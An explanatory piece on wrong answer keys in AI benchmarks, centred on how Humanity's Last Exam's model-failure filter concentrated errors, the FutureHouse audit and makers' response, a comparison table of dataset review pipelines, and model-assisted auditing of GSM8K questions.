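As with the stumpers that vendors sell, a model could "fail" a question because the author's answer key was wrong. Let *w* be the share of attempts with a wrong key, and let *f*_w and *f*_r be the chances that the models fail a question with a wrong key and a right key. The share of wrong keys among the questions that pass the filter is

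$$
\frac{w f_w}{w f_w+(1-w)f_r}.
$$

The denominator is the share of all attempts that passed the filter, about 13,000/70,000, or 18.6%. Models fail almost every question with a wrong key, so *f*_w is close to 1. The filter therefore multiplied the share of wrong keys by about 5.4. If 3% of attempts had a wrong key, 16% of the questions that reached reviewers did, and if 5% did, the share among those questions was 27%.

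These figures are rough because an author could make several attempts with one question. But repeated attempts make the problem worse, because authors have to keep rewriting questions that are too easy, while a question with a mistake in its answer key passes immediately.

The reviewers then had to find the wrong answer keys. If they approved questions with wrong keys half as often as the others, a starting error rate of 27% would fall to about 16%. Reducing it to 2% would have required approving those questions about one eighteenth as often as the others. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its full accuracy. Reviewers can notice an unclear question in that time, but they can rarely solve one at the edge of a specialist's knowledge.

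### The audit and the makers' response

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using human experts and one of its own agents. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

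Some of the contradicted answers may be right, since published papers can be wrong or out of date. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its agent could find errors. But its explanation, that the makers' way of selecting questions encouraged mistakes, is consistent with how the filter would affect the error rate. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

The makers responded by revising their paper and reviewing a subset covering biology, chemistry and health themselves. They estimated that experts disagreed with 18% of the official answers. The rate rose to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure, when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute was therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

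Even 18% is high for a test of expert knowledge, and wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If 18% of all the test's keys were wrong and the model never matched a wrong one, about 70% of the questions it missed would have wrong keys. The actual share could be much lower, because the 18% comes from a few subjects and some keys may have been corrected.

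HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, as Artificial Analysis notes in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). A shorter test isn't necessarily more accurate. If 450 of the original 2,500 answers in the key were wrong, the makers would have had to remove or correct about 430 of them for the new version to have a 2% error rate. Having new experts redo 100 random questions as a check, as Mercor did with tasks from its own benchmark, would cost $15,000 at one hour per question and $150 an hour.

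### Comparing the pipelines

The published quality figures measure different things, so they can't rank the datasets.

| Dataset | Tiers | What sends an item onward | Share checked by people | Published sign of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Annotators, then auditors | Random sampling of explanations | Sample of explanations | More than 350 annotators removed |
| Cheems training data | Human labels, then a reward model that filters GPT-4o's labels | No item-by-item escalation; the filter removes contradictions | People labeled about 10% of comparisons | Resulting reward model matches 83–86% of test labels |
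| GDPval | Advisory model, generalist, occupational expert, further expert | Every task continues | 100%, at least three times | 8.4% of tasks rated underspecified |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Reviewers, engineers, expert committee | Approval at each gate | 78% not awaiting quality control | 22% awaiting quality control |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | AI agent, then two reviewers | "Accept" or better from the agent | 100% of released tasks, by two people | Grader matches people on 96.9% of criteria |
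| Humanity's Last Exam | Models, then two rounds of expert review | Models fail the question | 100% of released questions | Experts disputed 18% of answers in the makers' subset; FutureHouse found about 30% contradicted |

Humanity's Last Exam contained errors even though people reviewed every question. The reviewers had too little time, and the filter had concentrated errors in their batch by keeping questions that models failed. The developers could have kept the filter and still treated each failed question as a possible mistake in the answer key. If several models gave the same answer and it differed from the question writer's, a second expert could have solved the question without seeing either answer. Models often share mistakes, so their agreement wouldn't prove the writer wrong, but it would show where experts with limited time were most likely to find an error.

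*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar check for tests that are already public. A language model is given the question, the official answer and several models' answers, then marks the question valid or invalid and gives a reason. Human experts review its judgments. The researchers tried this on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nearly all of which leading models could already solve. Human reviewers found about 30 invalid: roughly 28 had grading problems, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key.

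OpenAI's o1, an old model, identified invalid questions with 98% precision, so experts who reviewed the questions it flagged would waste little time on false alarms. They would also have to check a random sample of the questions it didn't flag to estimate how many invalid ones it missed.

Outsiders can do this kind of audit only if they can see the questions. *Agents' Last Exam* publishes 150 of its 1,490 task versions and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy in one respect, but it means outsiders can't check about nine tenths of the test.
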